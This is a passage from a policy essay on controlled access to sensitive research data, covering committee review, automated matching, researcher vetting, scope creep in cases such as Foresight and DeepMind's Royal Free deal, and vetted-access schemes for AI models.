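Standard codes can also standardise unfair conditions. Workshop slides from CIRM (2022), California's stem cell research agency, list modifiers that include "collaboration required" and "publication moratorium". The team sharing the data can use the first to make applicants work with it and the second to delay their papers, and a committee that applies the codes correctly will enforce both. These conditions protect the team, and it is hard to see how they help participants. They may still be justified, since scientists might not share data at all if competitors could publish first.

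### The DUOS experiment

Once a dataset's limits and a researcher's request are both in code, software can compare them. The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to do this. According to *Next Generation Data Access Models* (Lawson, 2020), the pilots were meant to test whether dataset limits and researchers' statements of purpose could be translated into codes, and whether an algorithm comparing the two would reach the same decision as a human committee.

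The Broad's own committee began using the system in early 2018, and six NIH committees had tested it by the end of 2020. In a comparison of 51 requests, the algorithm and the human committee agreed on every one.

Matching the committees on all 51 requests is a good result, but the sample is small. An algorithm that disagreed with committees on one request in 20 would still have about a 7% chance of matching them 51 times in a row. The number of refusals also matters, because if the committees approved every request, an algorithm that approved everything would match them perfectly. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Broad, don't report how many requests were refused.

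Much of the difficult work also comes before the comparison. Someone has to read the consent form and choose the codes, and applicants have to describe their purposes honestly. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics centre near Cambridge, had coded about a third of its datasets when one of its policy officers described the work, according to GA4GH's *Automating access to human genomics datasets*. The rest would take longer because administrators had typed the limits on their use as free text, and staff would have to interpret each one.

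Rahimzadeh and colleagues defend such software on the basis of procedural justice, which requires independent criteria for the right outcome and a reliable way to reach it. Software treats identical requests the same way and leaves a record that an applicant could use in an appeal. I see no gap in this argument when the question is whether a project fits a consent form, but the argument is weaker when people disagree about the criteria.

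All the committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (2024) rejected fully automating access decisions. One said that committees should look critically at the nature of the research as well as its scientific quality, which was partly why theirs included community members. Opposition was weaker in the 2024 survey, where 23% had no interest in automatic decisions and 46% were interested but unsure how such a system would work.

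For now, DUOS suggests a decision and the committee makes it. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, says researchers can already use it to request some of the institute's datasets. Its developers plan to automate decisions on the least restricted data first. A committee has little to judge about such data, which is also an argument for registered access, where an archive vets the researcher but does not review each project. The method would not transfer easily to AI models. Model weights come with no consent form, so whoever controlled access would have to write the list of permitted uses before software could apply it.

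### Do committees favour their own side?

There is little direct evidence of gatekeeper bias, meaning that committees systematically favor certain applicants or proposals. A good test would send committees the same proposal from a collaborator and from a stranger, but none of these researchers did this. They describe committees' rules and report some counts of their decisions.

Some access rules openly favor the data producers. DIRECT, a European consortium of diabetes researchers, required that outside requests not undermine or conflict with its own objectives, according to *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* (2018). This protects members who put years of work into the data. It could also exclude a critic who wanted to recheck the consortium's main results, even though such a check would count as a public benefit under the UK criteria.

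The most detailed counts of committee decisions come from Dementias Platform UK, which lets researchers send one application to the committees of many cohorts, studies that follow the same people for years. Between November 2017 and January 2019 it received 160 proposals and stopped 40 for being too vague. Individual cohorts considered 377 requests from the remaining proposals, approving 171 (45%) and declining 80 (21%), according to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (2020).

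In 49 of the 80 refusals, the data did not exist or were not relevant to the analysis. Rivalry could have played a part in the other 31, about 8% of all requests, but there may be innocent explanations for those too. Another 78 requests were closed because either the applicant or the cohort had not replied after 200 days. A committee that never replies has in effect refused without giving a reason, but the figures combine these cases with those where the applicant lost interest. The shared application form saved researchers effort but did not require anyone to reply.

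Central review seems to do better. The US National Cancer Institute uses one website to handle requests for data from two large cancer screening trials. *Data sharing in clinical trials* (2017) reports that from November 2012 to October 2016 the institute approved 93% of 215 requests for one trial and 89% of 240 for the other. Most of the projects it rejected had aims that were not feasible with the data. These approval rates are about twice the dementia platform's, but the comparison is rough because people requesting data from two well-documented trials are less likely to ask for data that do not exist.

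The International Cancer Genome Consortium set up a central office to handle requests for data from its many member projects, but the office can release only data it has received. In *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (2012), the office's staff reported that it was a challenge to get the projects to release their data on time. Even if a project team cannot refuse an applicant, it can still delay access by depositing its data late.

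Some refusals may come from caution rather than rivalry. Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* argues that unclear terms and fear of liability lead committees to share less than they could. Terra, a Broad Institute platform, has an interest in promoting DUOS, but the same fear of blame makes other data holders cautious too.

### Uneven standards, reasons and appeals

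Applicants to the same archive can also face different requirements from their own institutions. Of the 80 dbGaP users in the 2014 survey, 16% had needed a full review by their local ethics board and 38% a shortened one, while 35% said their institution had waived the requirement or never had one. The type of institution did not explain the difference.

NIH has tried to make its own access process more uniform. Since November 2025, its controlled-access repositories have had to use committees that are registered with NIH, follow standard materials, and have a charter and a member list. From December 2025 to March 2026, NIH also consulted on a draft policy that would set uniform expectations for controlled access across its programmes, according to CITI Program, a research training provider. It is too early to say whether either measure has made decisions more consistent.

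NIH gives rejected applicants a reason, but only in private. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, where drug companies share data from their trials, publishes the reasons companies give for declining enquiries about studies that the site does not list. Several companies have often said they could not make the data anonymous, and anyone who doubts that explanation can ask why other companies managed it. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* (2017) reports the outcomes of the 172 proposals that the site received for listed studies between June 2014 and February 2017. At the time of the count, the site had approved 142, 37 of them with conditions. It had declined only two outright and advised 17 other applicants to revise and resubmit.

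Appeals are the least developed of these remedies. NIH's guidance tells a rejected applicant to make the necessary changes and resubmit, which can fix a flawed application but doesn't correct a mistake by the committee. Even the UK panel hears appeals only on errors of procedure. An applicant who thinks a study team refused her to protect its own paper needs someone outside the team to review the decision, and a committee of two to four colleagues cannot provide that.

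## Is it enough to vet the researcher?

A scientist who has handled patient data carefully for twenty years still needs a committee's approval for each new study, even though much of what the committee checks has not changed since the last time. A data holder could instead vet her once by confirming her identity, training her, and having her sign an agreement, and then let her work on any question the rules permit.

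The UK scheme for government records accredits researchers for five years but also accredits each project separately. The economist studying care leavers could finish that project with four years of accreditation left and still need new approval to ask the same question about people who looked after a sick parent as children.

The researcher's accreditation covers her competence and conduct, not what she wants to find out. Under the *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation draft, she could lose it for hiding relevant information when she applied, failing the training, breaking an agreement with a data owner, or negligently letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data. The Authority could then pass her name to the other secure data services, and she could appeal. A beginner may work under a fully accredited researcher who takes responsibility for everything the beginner does.

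One ground in the *Digital Economy Act 2017* draft is much vaguer. A researcher can lose accreditation for bringing the scheme "into disrepute", and the wording does not limit this to misconduct. An official who could not block a project because of its topic might use this ground against the researcher who proposed it.

### Registering the person

All of Us, a research programme run by NIH, relies mainly on vetting the researcher. It collects health records, survey answers and DNA from volunteers across the United States and aims to enrol at least a million. Researchers analyse the data on a cloud platform, the Researcher Workbench, and may not take individual records off it.

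A researcher can join only if her institution has signed an agreement with the programme. She then proves her identity, takes a course on responsible research and signs a code of conduct. She needs further training to use genomes and other more sensitive data. Once registered, she can start work by opening a workspace, an area of the platform where her team keeps its code and selected data. For each workspace, she has to describe what she is studying, how, and what she expects to find. The programme publishes the description, but no committee has to approve it first.

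The postdoctoral researcher looking for melanoma variants could not apply to dbGaP herself, but she can register with All of Us in her own name and start work as soon as she has met the conditions.

A Resource Access Board reviews research afterwards. It can examine any workspace for breaches of the code, which forbids research that stigmatises participants. Researchers unsure about their plans can ask the board for advice, and anyone troubled by a published description can ask for a review. If a researcher breaks the code, the programme can close their account and inform their institution.

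More than 10,000 researchers had registered with All of Us by late 2024. The design can therefore admit many people, but the number is little evidence of how they behave. As with dbGaP, misuse may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it. All of Us needs good detection even more than dbGaP does, because nobody has screened the projects beforehand.

Genomics has a similar arrangement, called registered access, for data that falls between what anyone can download and what a committee controls. The applicant logs in with a verified identity, declares that she is a genuine researcher and accepts standard conditions, such as not trying to identify anyone in the data.

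GA4GH's Passport standard lets a researcher carry such credentials from one archive to another. A Passport is a digital record of signed statements about its holder, called "visas". A visa can state that she works at a certain university, that she counts as a genuine researcher, that she has accepted a set of terms, or that a committee has granted her access to a named dataset. It can also record whether the researcher herself, an official of her institution or a data access committee vouched for the statement. The receiving archive's software uses the visas to determine whether to give her access.

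An archive that uses passports must therefore still choose between the two designs. One archive might admit anyone with a visa for researcher status, while another might accept only a committee's grant for a particular dataset. Passports save researchers from proving the same facts repeatedly, but they do not shorten the wait for a committee's decision.

### What each design misses

Suppose a statistician works for a lender that wants to know which schools' former pupils earn least, so that it can charge those people more for loans. He has the right degree, passes the training, and never reveals anyone's identity, so a check on him as a researcher would not stop him. A project reviewer who read his stated purpose would see a private gain and a likely harm, and would refuse the project.

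That works only if he states his purpose honestly. If he describes the work as a study of regional inequality, he may pass both checks, because reviewers read a form and don't see the analysis. Project approval also does little to prevent carelessness or a stranger's use of a stolen login, which training and identity checks are meant to reduce.

Even a dishonest description is useful later, because investigators can compare it with what the researcher did. All of Us gets much of this benefit without prior approval by requiring a published description of every workspace, but it gives up the chance to stop a harmful study before it starts. That loss is tolerable when the data stay on the programme's platform and the board can close a workspace. It is harder to accept if a study's first result does the damage.

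One advantage of person-based access is speed. Under project approval, a researcher who realizes halfway through that she asked the wrong question may have to go back to the reviewers. Vetting the person lets her follow up an unexpected result the same afternoon. This matters most in exploratory work, where researchers can't write the right proposal in advance.

Person-based access also stops the data holder from deciding which topics are studied. If accredited researchers may work on any permitted question, a critic does not have to persuade the people she is criticising that her question is worth answering.

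But the data holder still chooses who counts as a researcher. All of Us excludes independent scholars and scientists whose colleges have not signed the agreement, whatever they want to study. Gatekeeper bias can survive in these eligibility rules, and it may be harder to notice because the rules don't refer to research topics.

Fast entry also relies heavily on punishment, which works best on people who have something to lose and expect to be caught. A professor risks her job and her future access, and in the UK she could go to prison for disclosing someone's identity. Someone who plans to use the material once and disappear has much less reason to care about these penalties. So person-based access makes sense where the holder can see what users do and a single user can do only limited harm.

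### Vetted access to AI capabilities

The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic already vet people and organisations before letting them use their models for some sensitive work. Approved users do not get access to the weights. They send requests to a model on the company's or a cloud provider's machines, as other customers do, but the model refuses less often. This is still the lowest level of access in Bucknall and Trager's classification, and users cannot see the model's internal activations.

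The companies vet users because they often cannot tell a request's purpose from its wording. A request for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, can look the same whether the sender is testing her own company's server or planning to break into someone else's. OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program both have tiers.

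| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and controlled research on vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real |
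| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Testing systems by attacking them with permission, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |

Individuals mainly have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, asks them for a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is the person logging in. The key matters because approved accounts are a target for theft. OpenAI's identity check also includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

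Organisations applying for the stronger tiers need evidence of expertise. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access without an established credential must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply public information about its services and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. All Red Team Access applicants must declare that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

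OpenAI also considers an applicant's intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last factor resembles a public-benefit test, although it applies to the applicant rather than the research. It may favour large, well-known defenders over an unknown researcher with a good idea. A purchase does not guarantee approval.

The schemes unlock different things. Anthropic loosens only its cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved security firm gets no extra help with biology. It still forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. OpenAI's checks get narrower as the capability rises. Blue users get its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with standard safeguards, and only Red users get them with relaxed ones. A Red organisation needs further approval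 to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

These schemes still include some project approval. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams, the staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the system has authorised each test in advance. Approval therefore comes from the system's owner, not the AI company. This works well in cybersecurity because the party at risk is usually known and can say no. Anthropic also requires separate approval for each service a security firm wants to sell using its cyber access. OpenAI does not let firms use Daybreak access to serve customers, and sends those that want to do so to a partner programme.

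Both companies can also monitor users after approving them. Anthropic normally keeps enrolled users' data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations from data retention. By default, people review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users, and individuals lose their approval if they switch off the required account security.

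OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It has not said how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused one. When access depends on identity, a fault in the identity check can let in many people at once.

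Applicants have weaker protection than under the UK scheme. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. This may be adequate for a commercial service, but it would be a poor way to treat a researcher studying the company's own model.

These controls also depend on the model staying on machines controlled by the company or a partner cloud provider, which can log or refuse requests and close accounts. They don't work on someone who holds a copy of the weights, so vetting the person is a much better safeguard for access through a controlled interface than for handing over weights.

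### Biology and the institutions that vouch

Biology is harder because there is often no system owner who can authorise a test, and everyone may be at risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 redirects requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology.

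Anthropic is building a way around this for vetted scientists. Its *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026) says the company is working with the US government on a programme that gives life-science professionals its stronger Mythos models for research and development, and that it had enrolled the first participants. The programme appears to be the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, describes as specialised access for eligible life-science organisations.

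OpenAI's equivalent scheme, *Trusted access for biology research*, requires proof of identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. The purpose requirement would expose a shell company that suddenly wanted help with viruses. It would do less about a virologist with a harmful aim at a real institute, because almost anything she asked could fit the institute's mission.

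The case for vetting people is nevertheless stronger in biology than in most fields. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters on what a biological AI tool will answer cannot work well, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do and a novel threat may not match anything on a list of known threats. They propose adapting the rules that require banks to verify their customers and monitor transactions to prevent money laundering. In the first of their three tiers, research institutions would vouch for their scientists.

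A university knows its staff far better than an AI company can, but it may not have assigned anyone to vouch for them. Lavinda, a chemist, was awarded a workspace for 25 people on Anthropic's plan for scientists. As her university's policy required, she asked whether her team could use it for work with public data. She received an automatic ticket and, 18 days later, still had no substantive answer. This is one case, and the account is her own.

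Lavinda's wider survey suggests that the companies have not settled the matter either. She had an AI model code the public terms of ten academic access programmes in two separate passes. Most of the programmes offer credits, subscriptions or computing time. Nine stated who was eligible, but between five and seven did not specify who was liable for how people used the access. Seven reported no measure of use or results. If an institution vouches for a scientist who then misuses a model, terms like these leave it unclear who is responsible for the harm. A developer that wanted universities to vouch for people seeking access to weights would first have to settle who is responsible.

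## What happens when a project outgrows its approved purpose?

Researchers rarely follow an approved plan exactly. The economist studying care leavers might find that the earnings gap is widest among those who were excluded from school, and want to write a second paper about exclusion. If the reviewers agree to her request, she has expanded the project openly. Running the analysis without asking, because she already has the exclusion records, would be scope creep, the gradual use of access for questions nobody approved.

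Scope creep can also start with the data holder, if it uses records in a way it never described to the people in them. A hospital might pass patients' records to a software company, for example. A research team can also build something from the data, such as a trained model, that other people then use for purposes the reviewers never considered.

A secure data service can check a researcher's work against her approved plan. It is much less likely to check the work of the data holder, which writes the rules. Deleting the data at the end of a project has little effect on a model trained on it, because the model retains information from the data.

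### Holding researchers to a protocol

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), run by the UK's medicines regulator, supplies researchers with anonymised records from family doctors' practices. Each team first writes a protocol, a detailed plan of the study. CPRD's own researchers review routine protocols and can call on an expert committee, lay reviewers or data governance specialists (CPRD, *Study approval*, 2026). A Central Advisory Committee checks the quality of these reviews and considers any protocols that staff escalate. CPRD aims to respond within four weeks.

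The protocol also limits which data the team can analyse. In one CPRD agreement on Contracts Finder, the UK government's site for public contracts, the analysis data may include only variables that the protocol justifies: the exposure (such as a drug), the outcomes, and other factors the researchers need to adjust for. A researcher cannot go on to study alcohol if her data contain nothing about drinking. This limits scope creep but doesn't prevent it, because researchers can use a file with patients' ages, diagnoses and prescriptions to answer many questions besides the approved one.

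Under a policy that CPRD introduced in February 2020, teams can request changes to a protocol for three years and eleven months after its approval. After that, they can continue the approved analyses if they have a valid data extension, but any change to the protocol requires a new application.

Deciding which changes need approval is harder. *Information* (Mulunda, 2023), a guide for an NHS trust in Sheffield, sets out the usual distinction in UK health research between substantial and non-substantial amendments. Substantial amendments include changes likely to affect participants' safety or the balance of risk and benefit. Correcting errors, updating contact details and changing members of the research team are usually non-substantial. This distinction suits a drug trial better than a study of records, where a new research question poses no physical risk but may be one that the people in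 the data would object to.

The Health Research Authority's *Amendment request form*, for projects that use confidential patient information, suits data better. Applicants use it to state whether they are changing the data flows, data items, sources or purpose. No amendment takes effect until the applicant receives a final approval letter.

Unapproved work is difficult to find. Output checkers look for information that could identify people, so a table can pass their check while answering a question nobody approved. Public lists of projects let outsiders compare published work with its approved purpose. Sanctions include suspension and loss of access, but they can be applied only if someone notices the unapproved work.

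### The records that tested an app

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, agreed to share identifiable patient records with DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. The trust handed over the records of about 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test whether its app Streams was safe. DeepMind was developing Streams to warn doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

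Clinicians treating a patient can normally share her records without asking her each time, because she would expect them to. The trust relied on this principle, called implied consent for direct care. But testing software on patients' records does not treat those patients, and most of the 1.6 million patients did not have a kidney injury. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on patient confidentiality, concluded in 2017 that the trust had used the wrong legal basis.

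The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated for a year and ruled in July 2017 that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. The Commissioner found that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way and that the trust had told them too little for them to object. The trust said it needed that many records for safety testing, but the Commissioner was not persuaded.

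That last finding would have counted against the trust even if patients had known about the tests, because an acceptable purpose does not justify using an unlimited amount of data. The trust undertook to establish a proper legal basis for future tests, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The Commissioner did not fine the trust, and it could keep using the app.

### Foresight

The dispute over Foresight is about whether the researchers' approval covered their project. In 2020 the Health Secretary directed the health service to collect coded records from family doctors (GPs) in England for Covid-19 purposes only. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, obtained an agreement for a programme that linked these records to other health data to study how Covid-19 and other conditions affected each other. Sixteen universities were the programme's data controllers, which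 made them legally responsible for deciding how it used the data.

Independent advisers reviewed the agreement many times from 2020 onwards, and a group representing GPs reviewed it in June 2020 and July 2021. The programme's own Approvals and Oversight Board then decided on individual projects. Foresight began in 2023. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the regulator, the campaign group medConfidential says it searched the advisers' minutes and found no mention of Foresight.

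Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The research team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), describe eight datasets covering 57 million people and about eight billion events. According to the slides, the data were available only for Covid-19 research, the model and its predictions had to stay inside NHS England's secure data service, and industry partners could not see the data or the model.

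The public announcement, NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), gave a different impression. Published on 7 May 2025, it listed hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what Foresight might predict. A week later NHS England told its Advisory Group for Data that this use of data was "novel" and that it was looking at the governance of such projects, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025).

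The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known anyone was using GP data in this way. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure the data "isn't being used beyond its scope". Through a joint committee, the two bodies asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project, but said the project was strictly governed, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

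According to DESIblitz, NHS England also argued that the GDPR did not apply because the training data were anonymised. This argument is weak because each person's records remained linked together, even though NHS England had replaced names and NHS numbers with codes. medConfidential points out that the dates of a mother's three births probably match nobody else's, so anyone who knew them could find the rest of her medical history. Under ICO guidance, coded data of this kind are personal data.

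The researchers have a better case that Foresight was Covid-19 research. They tested its predictions for direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19, and a pandemic that disrupted the whole health service arguably had indirect effects on almost every illness. But if "indirect" covers that much, the Covid-19 condition excludes very little, and the people who agreed to that condition in 2020 may have understood it more narrowly.

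The advisory group's review of the programme's other projects shows how much people could disagree about what fell within the approved purpose. NHS England allowed no new projects under the agreement and sent the last eight to the group, which supported four and opposed four, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). medConfidential, however, wrote that the group had rejected most of them. The group opposed a study of emergency visits for dental problems because Covid-19 was not central enough to it, and a study of hospital use in the last year of life because it was too broad. It supported a study of cancer screening among people with severe mental illness, although Covid-19 could be seen as a secondary aim there too. Two members would have supported three of the four opposed projects, though one only if its team justified its relevance to Covid-19.

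So the programme had approved projects through its procedure that an outside group considered out of scope, although reasonable reviewers could disagree about most of them. In all eight cases, the group also found the documents unclear about which datasets the team would use.

In August 2025 the group received an update on Foresight in a confidential session, and in September the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from someone who had requested it (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)). The fullest account of the dispute's outcome comes from medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to Foresight. According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project.

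NHS England's web page still described Foresight as paused in July 2026. In a preprint published that August, which medConfidential quotes, the researchers reported that they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and run initial tests, but had not asked for any results to leave the secure service. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause. Training a model on data from almost the whole population of England has therefore produced no results that outsiders can check.

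OpenSAFELY, a separate service for research on GP records, feared that damage from the dispute could spread to it. Its oversight board asked NHS England to make clear that the service was unrelated to the disputed project (OpenSAFELY, 2025).

In February 2026 the Health Secretary directed NHS England to share pandemic GP records for wider health research, subject to conditions (NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). This is a new use by the data holder, and doctors' representatives objected to repurposing the records without asking patients. The health department replied that it would share data only from patients who had given explicit consent, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The direction would not cover Foresight, since 57 million people have not consented to it.

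### Who may keep the model?

The Foresight model stayed in the secure service, so its developers could not reuse it elsewhere. NIH imposed a similar restriction in a 2025 notice on generative AI and the agency's controlled-access human genomic data. A generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them, so sharing the model may mean sharing some of the records.

The notice allows researchers to train generative models as part of an approved project. They may not share the model or its parameters outside the project, or keep it after the project closes. In effect, NIH applies the same rules to the model as to the data. If the professor studying melanoma trained a generative model on dbGaP data, he would have to delete it along with the data when the project closed.

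This prevents almost all reuse, but it makes results harder to check. A critic who doubted the professor's findings would have to apply for the same data and train the model again. Similarly, when NHS England's advisory group reviewed the eight Covid-19 projects, several of which planned to build models, it warned that the training data would not be readily available after the programme ended, so anyone wanting to replicate the work needed to plan for that. The group also advised the universities to find out what people would use the models for after the projects finished.

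The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in 2025, lists the purposes for which health data may be reused. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. National bodies will issue permits for purposes that include health research, teaching and improving care. Only public authorities may use the data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Health research explicitly includes developing products, as well as training, testing and evaluating algorithms, so a team would not have to present an AI project as something else to qualify.

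The regulation also prohibits some purposes outright. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, such as refusing them a job or insurance or offering them worse loan terms. It also forbids marketing and the development of harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. The lender who wanted to know which schools' former pupils earn least could not do the same with health records, and no later amendment to his permit could make it lawful. These prohibitions protect against scope creep even where the permitted purposes are broad.

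It is less clear whether a trained model could leave the secure environment, because users may take out only anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case. The EU permits more than NIH in principle, but a researcher may not know until the end of a project whether she can keep the model she trained.

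### The cost of a fixed purpose

A fixed protocol protects privacy and also encourages honest reporting. If the protocol lists forty outcomes and the team reports only the two that support its theory, a reader with the protocol can see that the other thirty-eight are missing.

Exploratory researchers cannot provide such a plan, because their aim is to find out which questions are worth asking. Much interpretability research on AI models is exploratory. Researchers often use software to break a model's internal activations into thousands or millions of recurring patterns, then look at what triggers each one. They can't list the patterns beforehand, so they can't justify them one by one as CPRD applicants justify variables.

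A researcher approved to study why a model refuses dangerous requests might notice a pattern that becomes active whenever the model seems to recognise a test. The pattern may matter more for safety than her original question. Under a strict protocol she would have to stop and apply again, while a loose one would hardly limit her. Reviewers could partly avoid this problem by specifying what she may do to the model and leaving her hypotheses open.

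### Ways to allow for change

Programme-level approval gives researchers the most freedom. The data holder approves a broad programme once, and the programme's own board then approves each project. Foresight is the best-documented test of this approach, and the results are discouraging. GPs' representatives had last reviewed the programme two years before Foresight began, so they had no chance to object to training an AI model. The programme's board took about a month on average to decide, while CPRD aims to answer within four weeks even though it reviews each protocol separately. Programme approval might work better if an outside body regularly checked a sample of the projects, as CPRD's advisory committee checks the quality of its staff's reviews. NHS England's advisers checked a sample of the Covid-19 programme's projects only when the programme was closing.

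A pilot phase lets researchers start small, but it needs a cap on the data or on what they may do, because calling a project a pilot does not limit it. The announcement of Foresight described it as a "pilot study", although it used the records of almost everyone in England, and the Royal Free's safety test used 1.6 million records. The exploratory projects that ONS has proposed to stop offering did have a limit, because their researchers could not publish.

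Data holders can also pilot a new approval rule. In April 2026 NHS England proposed a standing precedent for reviewing OpenSAFELY applications, to be tested on six applications in two phases (NHS England's *AGD minutes 23rd April 2026* (2026)). Six applications can show that a rule is unworkable, but are probably too few to show how often it would approve a bad project.

With staged protocols, reviewers approve one step and use its results to decide on the next. In June 2025 the same advisory group declined to support a study of deaths among former professional footballers, partly because it doubted that the researchers could match players to health records reliably. It said it would support a version in which NHS England did the matching first and sent the team only statistics on how well it had worked. The team could then decide whether to continue before receiving anyone's linked records.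 Staging suits this study because the second step depends on whether the matching works. I know of no comparison showing that staged projects produce better research or fewer breaches.

A quick way to amend an approval is the most promising remedy for researchers who find something unexpected, but it needs clear limits. NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) give an example. A study of whether London's low-emission zone improves children's respiratory health wanted to add data on dispensed medicines. NHS England's senior information risk owner, the executive responsible for data risks, approved the change before the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) discussed it. The group agreed with the decision but wanted clearer documentation of why the new data fitted the families' consent.

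At the same meeting, the group learned that the same executive had approved amendments to CPRD's own agreement with NHS England. One amendment let CPRD supply NHS England data to third parties for clinical trials, a much bigger change than adding medicines data to one study. The group had discussed the agreement two weeks earlier and was supportive. The agreement had reached version 14.2, and one member worried that people might overlook its long and complex special conditions.

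How an amendment is reviewed should therefore depend on what is changing. A new question using the same data and methods could go to an official for a quick decision, as straightforward applications do in the UK accreditation scheme. A new dataset, a new recipient or a new use of a trained model would go back to the full committee. The interpretability researcher could then follow the pattern she noticed as long as she was still only reading the model's activations. She would need fresh approval to retrain the model to strengthen the pattern, or to take a modified copy away.

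## How are commercial applicants and conflicts of interest handled?

Adding a company to a project is probably the amendment most likely to upset people. Someone who is happy for a university to study her medical records may object to an insurer running the same analysis. She may dislike anyone profiting from information she had to give to a doctor or tax office, or fear that the company will use what it learns to charge her more. A company may also keep its results secret, in which case the public gets nothing. But companies develop most new medicines, so a data holder that excluded them all would prevent some research that patients want.

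### The rules for companies

The UK scheme for government records has no separate test for companies, so a firm must show, like any other applicant, that private gain is not its primary purpose. A payroll software firm could pass if it wanted to study how quickly low-paid workers move into better jobs, even if the work also gave it ideas for new products. It would fail if it wanted the records to find employers who might buy its software.

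The duty to publish probably deters more companies than the public-interest condition does, because a company would be paying for a study that its competitors could read for free.

Some data holders also charge companies more. Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes of NHS patients, gives approved academics free access but charges industry. By contrast, a secure data service for government records can lose its accreditation under the UK Statistics Authority's published criteria if it charges more than its costs. The service therefore gains nothing by favouring a rich applicant, but the public gets no share of any profit.

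The National Data Guardian's 2022 guidance, *What do we mean by public benefit?*, covers uses of health and care records beyond a patient's own care. Reviewers should weigh the expected benefits against the risks. A company may make money from the work if the public benefits too, but a use that served only private profit would not qualify. Reviewers have a lot of discretion under this guidance and less under the EU's health data regulation, which bans using the data for marketing or harmful insurance decisions whatever the benefits.

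### Insurers and hospital records

In February 2014 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Staple Inn Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, had obtained 13 years of English hospital records covering 47 million patients. The NHS Information Centre had released the records in 2012, and the society used them in research meant to help insurers price critical illness cover, which pays policyholders who develop a serious disease.

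The society did not need names for this work. An insurer can raise premiums for everyone of a certain age in a certain kind of area without identifying any of them. De-identification protects individuals from exposure but does not protect a group from higher premiums, which is why insurers' use of data worries people even when the data are secure.

The Health and Social Care Information Centre, which had taken over the records in 2013, conceded that its predecessor should have looked at the request more closely. One of the Centre's directors, Sir Nick Partridge, then reviewed its predecessor's data releases. He reported in June 2014 that there had been 3,059 releases between 2005 and 2013, of which his team had examined about a tenth in detail. In two cases they could not establish who had received the data. Partridge recommended that the Centre tighten its agreements, audit recipients and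 regularly publish details of its releases.

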